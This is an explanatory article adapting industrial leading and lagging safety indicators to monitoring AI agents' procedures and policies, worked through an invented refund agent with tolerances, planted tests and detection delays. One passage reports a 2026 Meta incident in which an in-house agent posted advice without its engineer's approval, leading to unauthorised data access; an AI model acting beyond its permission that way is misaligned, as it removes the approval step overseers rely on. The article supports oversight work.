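# Leading and lagging indicators for monitoring the procedures and policies of AI agents

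## What leading and lagging indicators mean for an AI agent

Organisations use leading and lagging indicators to judge whether their safeguards against failure still work. A leading indicator measures, before a failure happens, whether the safeguard against it is in place and working. A lagging indicator counts failures that have happened in actual use, whether or not they did any harm. For a fire door, the share of monthly inspections in which the door closed properly is a leading indicator, and the number of fires that spread through the doorway is a lagging one.

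The terms "leading indicator" and "lagging indicator" developed in economics and then in the chemical industry. They now also apply to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that carry out tasks by taking actions through software tools, such as paying out money or changing a customer's record. An organisation that runs an agent writes instructions and limits for it, and then has to find out whether they still work after prices, products, tools or the underlying model change.

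### An invented refund agent

A hypothetical retailer uses a customer-service agent to decide 500 refund requests a day. The agent reads each request, looks up the order, and either pays the refund through a payment tool or refuses it. It must pass any refund above 200 dollars to a person. It gets about 2% of cases wrong, or about ten a day. The retailer discovers a wrong refund 21 days later on average, for instance when its accounts department compares payments with returned goods.

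The retailer has written a procedure, which lists the steps the agent should follow for this kind of task: find the order, check the purchase date against the return window, check that the item has arrived back, decide, and record the reason. It has also written policies, which are rules on what the agent may or must do, such as the 200-dollar limit. (In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the learned mapping from situations to actions.) Procedures and policies are both controls, meaning safeguards intended to prevent or limit failures. Other controls include the approval step and an automatic check in the payment tool that rejects a second refund on the same order.

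Each time the agent handles a request, the software stores a trace, which is the sequence of inputs, model outputs and tool calls in that run. Staff can read traces to see what the agent did, but nobody is likely to read 500 a day. The retailer might therefore give part of the work to a model judge, a language model that grades an agent's traces or outputs.

A typical wrong refund in this example is a silent failure because it raises no error or alert that a person could act on. The agent refunds 80 dollars for a coat that the customer bought too long ago, the payment goes through, the customer is content and the logs look normal. The 21 days are the detection delay, which is the time from a failure until someone who can act on it learns of it. If wrong refusals take as long to discover as wrong refunds, about 210 wrong decisions are undiscovered at any time.

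### From economics to the refinery

Economists call a statistic leading when it tends to turn before the economy does. Safety specialists borrowed the term from them, as Mazri recounts in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging* (2024). The term became less precise in the process. Economists largely agree on what counts as a turning point in a series of figures, whereas in safety, what an indicator should precede may be an explosion, the breakdown of one barrier, or a slow change in how an organisation works.

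The best-known industrial definitions of the terms come from *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254, 2006), a guide that Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), produced with the Chemical Industries Association. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases, as opposed to slips and falls. HSE complained that too many companies relied on failure data and so discovered a weak control only after something had gone wrong. It recommended "dual assurance", which means tracking one leading and one lagging indicator for each important control and reading them together.

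A leading indicator, in HSE's wording, requires "a routine systematic check that key actions or activities are undertaken as intended". A lagging indicator shows when a control has failed to deliver its intended outcome. The failure of a significant control counts even if it doesn't lead to an injury or leak. For a maintenance programme, the leading indicator might be the percentage of safety-critical equipment that engineers inspected on schedule, and the lagging indicator the number of breakdowns from worn parts. HSE also wanted each leading indicator to have a tolerance, the value at which somebody must alert the people who can act.

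HSE expected the method to suit any enterprise that needs assurance that its systems and procedures still operate as intended, and it applies fairly easily to the refund agent. For the approval step, the retailer could send made-up requests above 200 dollars to a test copy of the agent each week and use the share that the agent passes to a person as a leading indicator. The lagging indicator is the number of real refunds above 200 dollars that went out without approval.

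The subject became urgent after an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170 on 23 March 2005. At the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board, BP set up an outside inquiry, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, James A. Baker III. The panel found that BP's managers had relied mainly on injury rates to monitor process safety. The refining business's annual safety report for 2005 tracked eight figures, all about injuries, vehicle accidents or the environment. Leaks at Texas City, which the industry calls losses of containment, had risen from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. BP had those numbers, but the panel saw no sign that managers used them to improve performance.

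The Baker panel concluded that "relying exclusively or predominantly on lagging indicators" was "ill-advised", and told BP to adopt an integrated set of leading and lagging indicators within six months. According to Wilkinson's *Progress on Process Safety Indicators*, a discussion paper for the Chemical Safety Board, much of the later work on indicators followed from Texas City. One result was an American industry standard, API's *Recommended Practice 754*, now in its third edition (2021).

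The sociologist Andrew Hopkins then found that neither founding document used its key terms consistently. In *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009), he argued that the panel had faulted a refinery's injury rate for lagging, when the problem is that it measures everyday hazards such as falls and strains rather than major ones. The leak count was also a lagging indicator by the panel's own classification, and it had risen 52% in two years. The panel also recommended a new lagging indicator for BP, an index of fires, explosions, releases and the injuries they cause. Hopkins is right about the passage he criticises, although elsewhere in its report the panel explained clearly that injury rates reveal little about major hazards.

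The retailer could make the same mistake with its refund agent if it watches response times and customer ratings. Both can look excellent while the agent overpays, because customers have little reason to complain about receiving money they weren't owed. A leading indicator of response time would not reveal the overpayments either.

### Three kinds of measure, sorted three ways

Hopkins noticed that the indicators in the HSE guide fall into three kinds, and that the inconsistencies appear only when HSE tries to sort them into two categories.

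Activity measures record whether people carried out the planned checks, such as the proportion of alarm tests done on schedule or, for the refund agent, the share of procedures that staff reviewed on time. Check results record what the checks found, such as the proportion of alarms that failed when engineers tested them or the share of the refund agent's procedures that failed their test. The remaining indicators count failures in use, such as alarms that did not sound when they should have or refunds that the agent got wrong for real customers.

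Activity measures and check results can move in opposite directions, so it is useful to keep them separate. A company may fall behind with its tests while all its equipment works, or test everything on time and find that much of it is broken. Hopkins pointed out that the Baker panel's examples of leading indicators were all activity measures; the panel never mentioned test results. The Energy Institute similarly wrote in its briefing note *Performance indicators* (2011) that doing inspections on time does not show that they were effective, and that the number of defects found may be the better indicator.

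Hopkins showed that HSE sorted the three kinds in three different ways. Under its formal definition, an indicator is leading if a routine check discovers the failing and lagging if an incident reveals it. That definition has no place for activity measures, since a late inspection is not a discovered failing, yet HSE's suggested leading indicators regularly include them. One of its example lagging indicators counts safety-critical alarms that fail "either in use or during testing", so a bad test result counts as lagging rather than leading. That example reflects another idea in the guide, that leading indicators measure inputs and lagging indicators measure outcomes.

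| Kind of measure | Formal definition | Most of the examples | Inputs versus outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks done (activity measure) | unclassified | leading | leading |
| Defects that checks found (check result) | leading | leading | lagging |
| Failures in use | lagging | lagging | lagging |

There is a reasonable argument for the last column. An alarm that fails its test today was probably already broken yesterday, while the plant was running. Similarly, if the test copy of the refund agent pays out 300 dollars without approval on Monday, the live agent may have been doing the same since the previous test.

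The sorting in the middle column still suits an AI agent best, with activity measures and check results as leading indicators and failures in use as lagging ones. It separates failures that reached customers from failures that happened only in a test. A count that mixes the two rises whenever an organisation tests more, which would make more testing look like worse performance. A check result can also reveal a fault before it harms any customer, which is the main purpose of a leading indicator.

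Under this sorting, errors found by reviewing traces can be a lagging indicator. Suppose staff read a planned sample of last week's traces and find three wrong refunds. The count is lagging because the agent has already paid the customers, although HSE's formal definition would make it leading because a routine check found the errors. The review does shorten the detection delay, which would otherwise be 21 days for this retailer.

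The Energy Institute observes that the same number can also be a leading indicator of one failure and a lagging indicator of another. The count of refunds above 200 dollars that skipped approval is a lagging indicator for the approval step, because each of those refunds is a failure of that step. The count may well be a leading indicator of the large fraudulent payout that the step exists to stop. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, put such events in their own category. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Better PSM Metrics* (2008), the center classed near misses as lagging because they had happened, but also treated them as good signs of conditions that could lead to a severe incident.

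The labels "leading" and "lagging" may not matter much. Hopkins thought they made little difference so long as a company measured how well its controls worked. *The Use of Process Safety Performance Indicators to Ensure the Effective Management* (Travers, Beckett and Carter, 2008), written by HSE staff, similarly advised companies not to spend long deciding which type an indicator is. Mazri goes further and regards the typology as ill-defined, since whether a measure leads or lags depends on who uses it and for what. He does credit HSE's guide with tying both indicators to a single control, which makes the path from one to the other short enough to examine. For an agent, the organisation can remove much of the ambiguity by recording which control and which failure each indicator refers to.

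### Whether the events are frequent enough to form a rate

Hopkins replaced the question of whether an indicator is leading or lagging with the more practical question of whether the events happen often enough, in the period of interest, to form a meaningful rate. If they do, a chart of the rate shows whether safety is improving, even if the indicator is a lagging one. If years pass without an event, there is no rate to chart, and one occurrence does not prove that safety has got worse.

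Which indicators are useful depends on the scale being monitored. A regulator can track deaths across an industry and try to reduce them. A single site may go many years without a death, so its managers learn almost nothing from that figure and need to track something more frequent, such as injuries, or leaks where the concern is explosions. The American standard, from API, makes a similar division. It sorts indicators into four tiers, with the upper two suited to nationwide public reporting and the lower two intended for use inside individual facilities. The useful time period is also shorter at smaller scales. Wilkinson notes that regulators typically work with years of data and company boards with about a year, while plant staff need information in near real time.

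The refund agent makes ordinary errors often enough for the retailer to track them as a rate. In a week of 3,500 cases, the retailer should expect about 70 wrong decisions, give or take about eight by chance (one standard deviation) if errors occur independently. If the error rate rises from 2% to 3%, the expected number becomes 105, more than four standard deviations higher. The retailer could detect that rise from one week of cases, but only after the errors had come to light. A single day is too short, because 15 errors instead of the expected ten could easily be chance.

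In the same invented example, suppose the agent pays several thousand dollars to a fraudster once in 365,000 cases. At 500 cases a day, that happens about once in two years. The chance of a year with no such loss is about 61%, and if some change doubles the risk, it is still about 37%. The retailer can therefore infer very little from a year without a loss about whether the risk has doubled. The same count is a sound indicator for a supplier that runs the agent for 1,000 retailers of this size, because it would see about 500 of these losses in a normal year and about 1,000 after the change.

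Hopkins advises moving upstream, towards the causes, only as far as it takes to find something countable. The retailer could therefore count skipped approvals instead. Suppose 25 requests a day exceed 200 dollars and the agent wrongly pays 1% of them without approval. That makes one skipped approval every four days, or about 90 a year, which is enough to compare one quarter with the next. Travers and colleagues similarly advise chemical plants to set a lagging indicator at the least serious event that staff can reasonably detect, so that enough data accumulate to show a trend.

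An agent's operator can also create situations that test a procedure, which a refinery mostly can't do. The retailer can send 300 made-up requests above 200 dollars to a test copy every week. At a 1% failure rate, about three would get past the approval step. If a faulty update raised the rate to 10%, about 30 would get through in the first test after the update. Separate evidence is needed to show that the made-up requests resemble real ones closely enough for the test results to be predictive.

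Where failures in use are frequent, Hopkins ranked them above both other kinds of measure, because each one shows that an accident has already got past some of the barriers. His example was Chinese coal mining, which by his figure killed well over 10,000 miners a year. If the mines carried out more safety audits and the deaths did not fall, nobody would say that safety had improved. That seems a good test of whether a safety programme works, but it works less well for day-to-day monitoring of an agent, because a death in a mine is generally known at once, whereas the refund agent's errors surface after three weeks. The retailer's error rate is statistically reliable but out of date, so the retailer has reason to want leading indicators even for its most common errors, which Hopkins's rule about frequency alone would not suggest.

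The argument about rates doesn't justify ignoring odd events, which can be too strange and rare to chart. According to Hopkins, a gas plant in Longford, Australia, had an unusual cold-temperature incident before its explosion, and the operator should have treated it as a warning but did not. If one trace shows the refund agent sending money to another customer's card, the retailer should investigate it the same day rather than wait for a trend.

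### Leading does not mean continuous

Discussion of AI agents tends to centre on real-time monitoring. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that regulators and AI developers now agree that safe use of agents requires it, but that the infrastructure to do it at scale does not yet exist in any mature form. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, likewise argues for detecting agents' failures as they happen, above all where the stakes are high and the actions hard to reverse. But a live dashboard can show lagging indicators, because how often someone looks at a measure doesn't determine whether it comes before the failure. For the refund agent, some indicators of each kind are watched live and others are checked less often.

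| | Leading | Lagging |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | share of automated test requests, one every few minutes, that the agent passes to a person correctly | live count of refunds above 200 dollars paid without approval |
| Periodic | quarterly review of whether the refund procedure is still correct | monthly comparison of refunds with returned goods |

The live count of rule violations is the entry that people most often misclassify. It updates by the second, but it is a lagging indicator because it counts failures that have already occurred. Travers and colleagues recommend continuous lagging indicators for chemical plants, so that engineers can see whether a control is holding or deteriorating. The quarterly review is slow and uses no live data, but it is a leading indicator because it can find a fault before the fault causes harm.

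Continuous watching shortens the detection delay, while a leading indicator provides lead time, the interval between its warning and the failure. If a refund takes an hour to leave the bank, a live count may let someone cancel it. Now suppose the retailer will cut its return window from 60 days to 30 on 1 April, and a reviewer notices on 1 March that the agent's procedure still has the old figure. The retailer has a month to correct one line. If it relied only on a live count of violations, it would learn of the error after the agent had paid the first refund under the wrong rule, and only if someone had already programmed the new limit into the counter.

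## Choosing indicators for an agent's procedures and policies

HSE's method for choosing indicators has six steps. A company puts someone in charge, works out what can go wrong, sets a lagging indicator for each control, sets leading indicators with tolerances, arranges reporting, and reviews the whole set every few years. The leading indicators come after the lagging ones because a company can't say which parts of a control are essential until it has agreed what the control is for.

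The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of industrialised countries, built on this method in its seven-step *Guidance on Developing Safety Performance Indicators for Industry* (2008). The guidance warns that many companies measure what they can rather than what they should. Companies that run AI agents are probably more prone to this than those that run chemical plants, because agent software already records the response time, cost and tool errors of every request.

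### From what can go wrong to a lagging indicator

HSE works through the example of a chemical storage site with 160 tanks, supplied by ship. It lists possible accidents, such as a fire in a tank, and then their immediate causes, such as corrosion or overfilling. A grid then matches each cause to the controls that guard against it. Staff competence guards against all seven causes, while the permit system for risky maintenance guards against three.

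The invented refund agent's main failures are paying refunds that customers aren't owed, refusing refunds that they are owed, and paying strangers. The retailer has an identity check in addition to the refund procedure and the 200-dollar approval rule. Before paying, the agent must obtain a code that the retailer sends to the phone number on the customer's account. If, as before, 25 of the 500 daily requests exceed 200 dollars, no person reviews the other 475, and the identity check doesn't stop a genuine customer from asking for too much. Only the refund procedure, therefore, can prevent most wrong refunds and all wrong refusals of small claims.

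Next, the company states the outcome that each control should deliver. HSE suggests asking why the control exists and what would happen without it. The answer can change what the company measures. An employee who approves every request without reading it satisfies the outcome "the agent follows the approval policy", but not the outcome "no refund above 200 dollars goes out unless a person has judged it correct".

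Each outcome then gets one lagging indicator, which shows directly whether the control achieved that outcome. HSE prefers to count failures, since success should be normal and counting successes would give managers too much data. It also recommends asking of each possible indicator, "would you know when this had happened?" The retailer would often not know that an impostor had collected a refund, but it can search the traces for refunds that the agent paid without first receiving the correct code. That count misses impostors who obtained the code, so a leading indicator has to cover them.

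### Which parts of the control to watch

To find the critical parts of a control, HSE asks which activities people must carry out correctly every time, which parts deteriorate, and which activities are most frequent. It allows at most two leading indicators for each control, because busy managers lose interest in long lists. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) similarly notes in *Safety Performance Indicators* that one level of an organisation typically has fewer than ten indicators in all.

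In the refund procedure, the agent must apply the rules correctly in every case, and the written rules go out of date whenever the retailer changes its terms. Two candidate indicators are therefore the number of made-up cases that a test copy of the agent decides wrongly and the number of rule changes that took effect before staff had entered them in the procedure. The approval rule requires the agent to hand the request over and the employee to read it. The retailer can test the employee by planting a few requests that deserve refusal in the approval queue, provided the payment tool can't pay them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a similar test for software controls, in which an organisation plants an action outside the agent's remit and checks that the system refuses and records it.

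The retailer should test the identity check with both simulated impostors and simulated genuine customers, and count how many of the genuine customers the agent refuses. If it tested only with impostors, an agent that refused everyone would get a perfect score. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes tracking such "false denies", meaning actions that a control blocks although a correct policy would allow them.

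HSE's own selections show how much the method leaves to judgement. For equipment inspections, it kept the share of equipment that worked when inspected and discarded the share of inspections done on time, because the first is closer to the outcome. For alarms it did the opposite, keeping the share of tests done on time and discarding the share of alarms that worked. The reasoning about inspections is more convincing. A company can't report how many alarms worked without testing them, so that measure already provides most of the information that the share of tests done on time would add. A percentage alone wouldn't show that fewer tests were being done, but the retailer can guard against this by reporting the counts, as in "4 wrong out of 300".

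### Setting tolerances

HSE wants the management team to set the tolerance, rather than the person responsible for the activity, because managers should decide when they want to intervene. The person running the activity also has a motive to choose a lenient tolerance, since a breach reflects badly on them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in which each layer of management has an incentive to pass on good news, so senior managers may receive only a small part of the information about a risk.

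However, the person who runs the activity usually understands it best, and some recent proposals for AI agents involve that person without letting them make the final decision. In *Recursive Governance* (2026), the head of a business line rates from 1 to 10 how much harm an agent could do, and the chief risk officer or a delegate must countersign the rating. The retailer's head of customer service could propose tolerances, and its management team could then decide on them.

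Before the managers choose a tolerance, they need to calculate how often errors would exceed it by chance and how reliably it would catch a real increase. In the invented example, about 70 of a week's 3,500 decisions are wrong, or 2%. If the managers set the tolerance at 2.7%, a week with 95 or more errors would breach it. Chance alone would cause a breach about once in eight years, but if the true error rate rose to 3%, about 85% of weeks would breach. A lower tolerance would catch smaller increases but cause more false alarms. These calculations don't show whether the original 2% error rate was acceptable, which depends on how much wrong decisions harm the retailer and its customers.

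A tolerance of zero may be useless. In the weekly test of 300 made-up requests above 200 dollars, the agent's usual failure rate of 1% would let at least one through in 95% of weeks, and managers would soon ignore the alarm. One remedy is to allow up to eight failures a week. The agent would then exceed the limit by chance about once in five years, while a faulty update like the one described earlier would still be obvious.

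The other remedy is to program the payment tool to reject any payment above 200 dollars without an approval code. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a similar fixed software rule, which raised the risk level of any operation involving another brand's data. It worked every time in production because it didn't rely on a model's judgement. With such a rule, zero becomes a sensible tolerance because a single failure would point to a fault in the software.

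A company can also derive a tolerance from the loss it will accept. In their framework for companies that develop the most capable AI models, Campos and colleagues pair a key risk indicator, which is a proxy for how large a risk is, with a key control indicator, which is a proxy for how well the safeguards work. Once a developer sets the risk it will accept, each level of the risk indicator requires a minimum level of the control indicator. If the developer can't reach that minimum, the framework requires it to stop development until it can.

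This approach also works on a small scale. Suppose impostors send the refund agent ten requests a day, each for 100 dollars, and managers accept an average loss of 10 dollars a day. The agent may then pay at most 1% of these requests. If the risk indicator, the number of attempts, rises to 50 a day, the limit falls to 0.2%. Testing must also increase, because it takes about 300 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 1,500 to show that it is below 0.2%. HSE's method has no direct equivalent of the risk indicator. This is a gap for an agent that faces fraudsters, because a control that performs as well as it did last year can become inadequate if the number of attempts rises.

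### What happens after a breach

HSE says there is little point in collecting the figures unless companies follow up every breach of a tolerance. If breaches are ignored, staff also learn that the tolerance doesn't matter. For lagging indicators, HSE goes further and wants companies to investigate every time a control fails to deliver its outcome. The retailer in the invented example could do this for skipped approvals, which happen about twice a week. Its investigators could not keep up with ten wrong refund decisions a day, so the retailer needs a tolerance on that lagging indicator as well and should group the errors by cause.

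The OECD adds that the company should specify in advance what it will do when an indicator crosses its threshold. It also suggests setting more than one threshold, so that a small deviation triggers a review and a large one triggers a stronger measure. For example, staff might read the failed traces if the refund agent makes more than 12 errors on 300 test cases, and withdraw the latest update the same day if it makes more than 24.

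Severe events should trigger a response the first time they occur, while common events can be tracked over time. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a paper on validating AI agents, recommends immediately blocking any action that violates a hard constraint, and using the rate of unsafe actions only to spot trends. *Policy Cards* (2025), which proposes machine-readable rules for agents, gives the example of an agent that sorts patients by urgency. The median time for a clinician to take over and review a case has a target of 15 minutes, measured over 30 days, but a single diagnosis or prescription issued by the agent on its own is enough to trigger the plan for reversing the latest change.

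### The refund agent's indicators

The table applies the method to the invented retailer. The management team sets every tolerance, and the owner is the person responsible for the control. A figure above the tolerance is a breach.

| | Refund procedure | 200-dollar approval rule | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Customers get the refunds they are owed and no others | No refund above 200 dollars goes out unless a person has judged it correct | Only the customer who placed the order gets the refund |
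| Lagging indicator | Share of a week's decisions that were wrong | Refunds above 200 dollars paid without approval | Refunds paid without the correct code |
| Tolerance | 2.7% | 0 | 0 |
| First leading indicator | Wrong decisions on 300 new made-up cases a week | Payments without approval in 300 made-up requests a week | Payments to made-up impostors in 300 attempts a week |
| Tolerance | 12 | 8 | 0 |
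| Second leading indicator | Rule changes missing from the procedure on the day they take effect | Wrong requests that staff approve, out of 20 planted a month | Made-up genuine customers refused, out of 300 a week |
| Tolerance | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Owner | Head of customer service | Finance manager | Fraud manager |
| Action on breach | Read the failed traces, correct the procedure, and withdraw the latest update if it caused the errors | Block payments above 200 dollars in the payment tool until staff find the cause; retrain approvers who miss planted requests | Hold refunds to any card other than the one used for the purchase; if the agent refuses genuine customers, let staff handle them |

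The retailer can justify some of these figures better than others. The figures of 2.7%, 12 and 8 are based on the agent's normal error rates. The limit of zero for impostors is based on the loss that managers accept. It will cause some false alarms, because an agent that pays only one impostor in 1,000 would still breach the limit in about a quarter of weeks. The limits of two missed requests and six refused customers are guesses, because the retailer has no records of either. HSE expects companies to get some tolerances wrong at first and to revise them.

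The first lagging indicator is a share rather than a count because the number of requests varies. In a busy week with 5,000 requests, the agent would make about 100 errors at its usual rate, exceeding a tolerance of 95 errors only because it had more requests. The OECD calls this adjustment indexing. In one of its invented examples, a chemical manufacturer divides the number of accidents caused by changes to the plant by the number of changes. In another, a small company keeps the plain count, because the percentage of accidents that stem from bad procedures could stay high even while accidents overall became rarer. A percentage is useful only if its denominator measures how often the failure could have happened.

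### Two candidates that the retailer rejected

The retailer in the invented example first considered counting large fraudulent payouts as the lagging indicator for the approval rule, but these happen only about once every two years, too rarely to give a meaningful rate. HSE rejected fires from faulty electrical equipment as an indicator in its storage site example for the same reason.

The second rejected candidate was the escalation rate, the share of requests that the agent passes to a person. Several published sets of measures for agents include it, and the software can calculate it without any tests. But it is too insensitive to serve as a leading indicator for the approval rule. If the agent's failure rate rose from 1% to 10%, the number of requests reaching a person would fall from about 173 a week to about 158. That number already varies by about 13 by chance, because some weeks bring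 a larger number of expensive returns. The weekly test with made-up requests would reveal the same change immediately.

The escalation rate is more useful as a measure of workload. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* points out that too few escalations let important actions through without review, while too many exhaust the people who must approve them. A sharp rise in the rate might explain why the retailer's approvers had begun to miss planted requests.

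### Reading the two kinds together

HSE recommends showing each lagging indicator beside its leading indicators, on a single sheet if possible. HSE also gives a rule for interpreting cases where the two disagree, though the OECD interprets these cases somewhat differently.

| Leading | Lagging | HSE's explanation | OECD's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Good | The leading indicator is too far from the part of the control that matters | The same, or the poor performance has yet to cause a failure |
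| Good | Poor | The control does not work | The leading indicator measures the wrong activity, or measures it too coarsely |

HSE's example for the first row is a company that measures the wrong thing. It counts how many employees have completed induction training, when safety depends on their skill at one particular task. But HSE's explanation is risky for an agent with a long detection delay, because poor leading results beside good lagging ones can also be a successful early warning. Suppose an update raises the refund agent's errors from 6 to 20 in 300 test cases. The count of real errors will look normal for about three weeks, because the retailer takes that long to discover them. If managers conclude that the test is irrelevant, the agent will make about 700 wrong decisions in those three weeks instead of 210.

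The retailer should therefore wait longer than the detection delay before it doubts the leading indicator, and act on the warning in the meantime. If the test results stay poor for two months and the recorded error rate on real cases doesn't change, the made-up cases probably don't resemble real ones. It's also possible that nobody is finding the errors, which would make the lagging indicator look good too.

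HSE and the OECD disagree less about the second row than it appears. HSE blames the control only if the leading indicators are closely linked to it, while the OECD questions whether that link exists. Reading the traces of wrong decisions can usually settle the question. If the agent followed the procedure and still paid refunds that customers weren't owed, the procedure is wrong, and the expected answers in the test probably contain the same mistake. If the agent departed from the procedure, the tests failed to reproduce whatever caused it to do so.

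One of the OECD's invented examples shows why a company has to investigate the reasons for its indicator results. At a small chemical firm, an indicator accurately showed that every operator knew about the new procedures, yet the number of accidents linked to procedures barely changed. Spot checks showed that operators didn't always follow the new steps. In interviews, they told the safety manager that some procedures contradicted others or relied on instruments that some tanks didn't have, so they had invented their own methods. Almost all the accidents involved those methods rather than a lack of awareness of the procedures.

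Good results can also hide a problem when an indicator is an average. In the OECD's example of a manufacturer, the number of change requests per reviewer stayed fairly constant over a year, even though one reviewer had retired and colleagues had taken over the work. The company replaced the average with a figure for each reviewer. In *Lead process safety metrics*, Gyenes more broadly advises managers in the chemical industry to challenge "green" results and ask how staff achieved them. For the refund agent, that could mean checking whether someone had removed the hardest cases from the weekly test.

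### Where published thresholds come from

Several sets of indicators for AI agents were published in 2025 and 2026, many with thresholds that a company could copy. Most of these thresholds are based on judgement, among those whose origin is clear. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) sets four maturity levels for the share of agents with a named owner, from below 50% to at least 99%, and labels the figures as derived from experts. *Beyond Component Testing* uses an unsafe-action rate of 0.02, but describes it as an example that each organisation must replace with a value based on its own risks and data.

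Campos and colleagues also label their worked example as fictional. In it, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. They propose that experts estimate such links from measurements and detailed accident scenarios, but concede that this remains difficult. Some AI developers have not attempted it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 0% for quantitative risk thresholds because the company had defined none.

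Measured values from real use are scarcer. *Agent-First Tool API* reports that its system escalated 18.3% of operations that changed data, and that fewer than 2% of escalations were unnecessary. These are results from one system, not recommended limits, but they show the risk of borrowing a threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that fewer than 15% of tasks should need a person. A manager who applied that limit to the system would have tried to reduce escalations that were nearly all justified, although the two percentages aren't strictly comparable because one is a share of operations that changed data and the other is a share of tasks.

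The same handbook sets a target of more than 85% for tasks completed correctly. At 85%, the refund agent would make 75 wrong decisions a day instead of ten, and the retailer would still be close to the target. General figures like this may help a company that has no data when it first launches an agent, but after a few weeks of use, its own error rates are a better basis for setting targets. It is also worth recording where each threshold came from, as the healthcare paper does, so that managers can see which tolerances to revise first.

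## Which measures can be watched continuously and which arrive after the failure

An organisation that bases its targets on its own error rates first has to find the errors, which takes 21 days on average in the invented refund example. How much the retailer can shorten this delay depends on what takes up the time.

### The parts of a detection delay

When a failure leaves evidence, software or a person records that evidence, someone reviews the record, and someone acts. The detection delay is the time from the failure to the review, provided the reviewer is able to act. Acting takes additional time, and the harm may continue until then.

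The table follows two mistaken refunds by the invented retailer. In one, the agent refunds a coat that the customer never returned. In the other, it pays an impostor who has obtained the customer's phone code.

| | Coat never sent back | Impostor with the code |
|---|---|---|
| Failure occurs | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Evidence exists | Day 0: the warehouse has no record of a return | Day 12: the real customer asks where the refund is |
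| Software records it | Day 0, in the trace | Day 12, in the complaints system |
| Someone reviews it | Day 21 | Day 14 |
| Someone acts | Day 22 | Day 15 |

In the coat case, the whole delay comes from waiting for review. The accounts department compares refunds with returned goods once a month, so a wrong refund goes unnoticed for 15 days on average before the next comparison, and staff then need six days to work through the mismatches. An automatic comparison every night could cut the delay from 21 days to one. In the impostor case, faster review would not reveal the problem before day 12, because until then the refund looks like any other.

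Evidence can also disappear before anyone records it. Suppose that at ten o'clock the warehouse wrongly lists the coat as returned, the agent pays, and the warehouse corrects its record at noon. Unless the trace contains the value the agent received, a reviewer will later blame the agent for the warehouse's mistake. According to *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, logs can capture each operation's inputs, results, time and cost, and the permissions that applied. But Partnership on AI found in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that the frameworks developers use to build agents do not consistently generate the records companies need for monitoring.

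An incident at Meta in March 2026 shows how hard it can be to say when the delay begins. The Information reported, from internal communications and an incident report, that a Meta engineer had used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question on an internal forum. The agent then posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), another employee followed the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff had access to company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A Meta spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent had only posted advice.

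*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes this as an agent that exposed data for two hours before anyone caught it, which leaves out the employee who acted on the agent's advice. The two hours include the time Meta took to close the access, so the exposure was probably detected sooner. If the failure is the unapproved post, however, the detection delay began before any data were exposed. A check on the agent's posts could have caught the unapproved post within seconds. The agent's trace would probably not have recorded the exposure, since a person caused it in another system.

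### Four groups of measures

The table sorts the common measures by how soon they become available, using the invented retailer's delays.

| When | Measure | Formula | Cases covered | Delay | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | Blocked tool calls | blocked calls ÷ attempted calls | all | seconds | wrong actions that the rules permit |
| Every step | Approval-rule check | large refunds paid without approval ÷ large refunds paid | all large refunds | seconds | approvals given without reading |
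| Every step | Missing inputs | steps lacking a required input ÷ steps that require one | all | seconds | inputs that are present but wrong |
| Every step | Tool errors | calls that return an error ÷ calls | all | seconds | wrong results returned without an error |
| Every step | Retries | repeated calls ÷ calls | all | seconds | wrong actions that succeed first time |
| Every run | Violation rate | runs that broke a rule ÷ runs | all, for rules that software can check | minutes | rules that nobody has turned into a check |
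| Every run | Handover rate | runs passed to a person ÷ runs | all | minutes | whether the agent passed on the right ones |
| Every run | Judge score | runs graded correct ÷ runs graded | all, or a sample | minutes to a day | mistakes that the model judge also makes |
| Scheduled | Test failure rate | failed cases ÷ test cases | no real cases | up to a week | real cases unlike the test cases |
| Late | Complaints | complaints ÷ decisions | customers who complain | days to weeks | customers who gain from the error |
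| Late | Reversals | decisions reversed ÷ decisions | cases that someone reopens | weeks | errors that nobody disputes |
| Late | Audit error rate | errors found ÷ cases audited | the audited sample | up to a month | rare errors |
| Late | Incidents | number per quarter | events that someone reports | hours to months | events that nobody recognises |

### Measures at every step

While the agent works, its software can record what the agent sent to each tool, what the tool returned, how long the call took and whether the tool rejected the call. The retailer can therefore calculate the first five rates for all its requests almost immediately.

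When the payment tool rejects a second refund on the same order, the agent has already made a mistake. The number of blocked calls is therefore a lagging indicator for the refund procedure, even though nobody lost money. If the number falls, the agent may have improved, or someone may have switched the check off. To find out which, the retailer needs to send the tool a test request that it should reject.

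Tool errors can be a leading indicator that the retailer watches live. If the warehouse lookup starts to fail, the agent can't check whether an item has arrived, and the retailer may find out before the agent makes a wrong payment. But the error rate doesn't change if the lookup returns yesterday's data without an error. A count of missing inputs has a similar weakness, since an empty field is much easier to detect than a false one.

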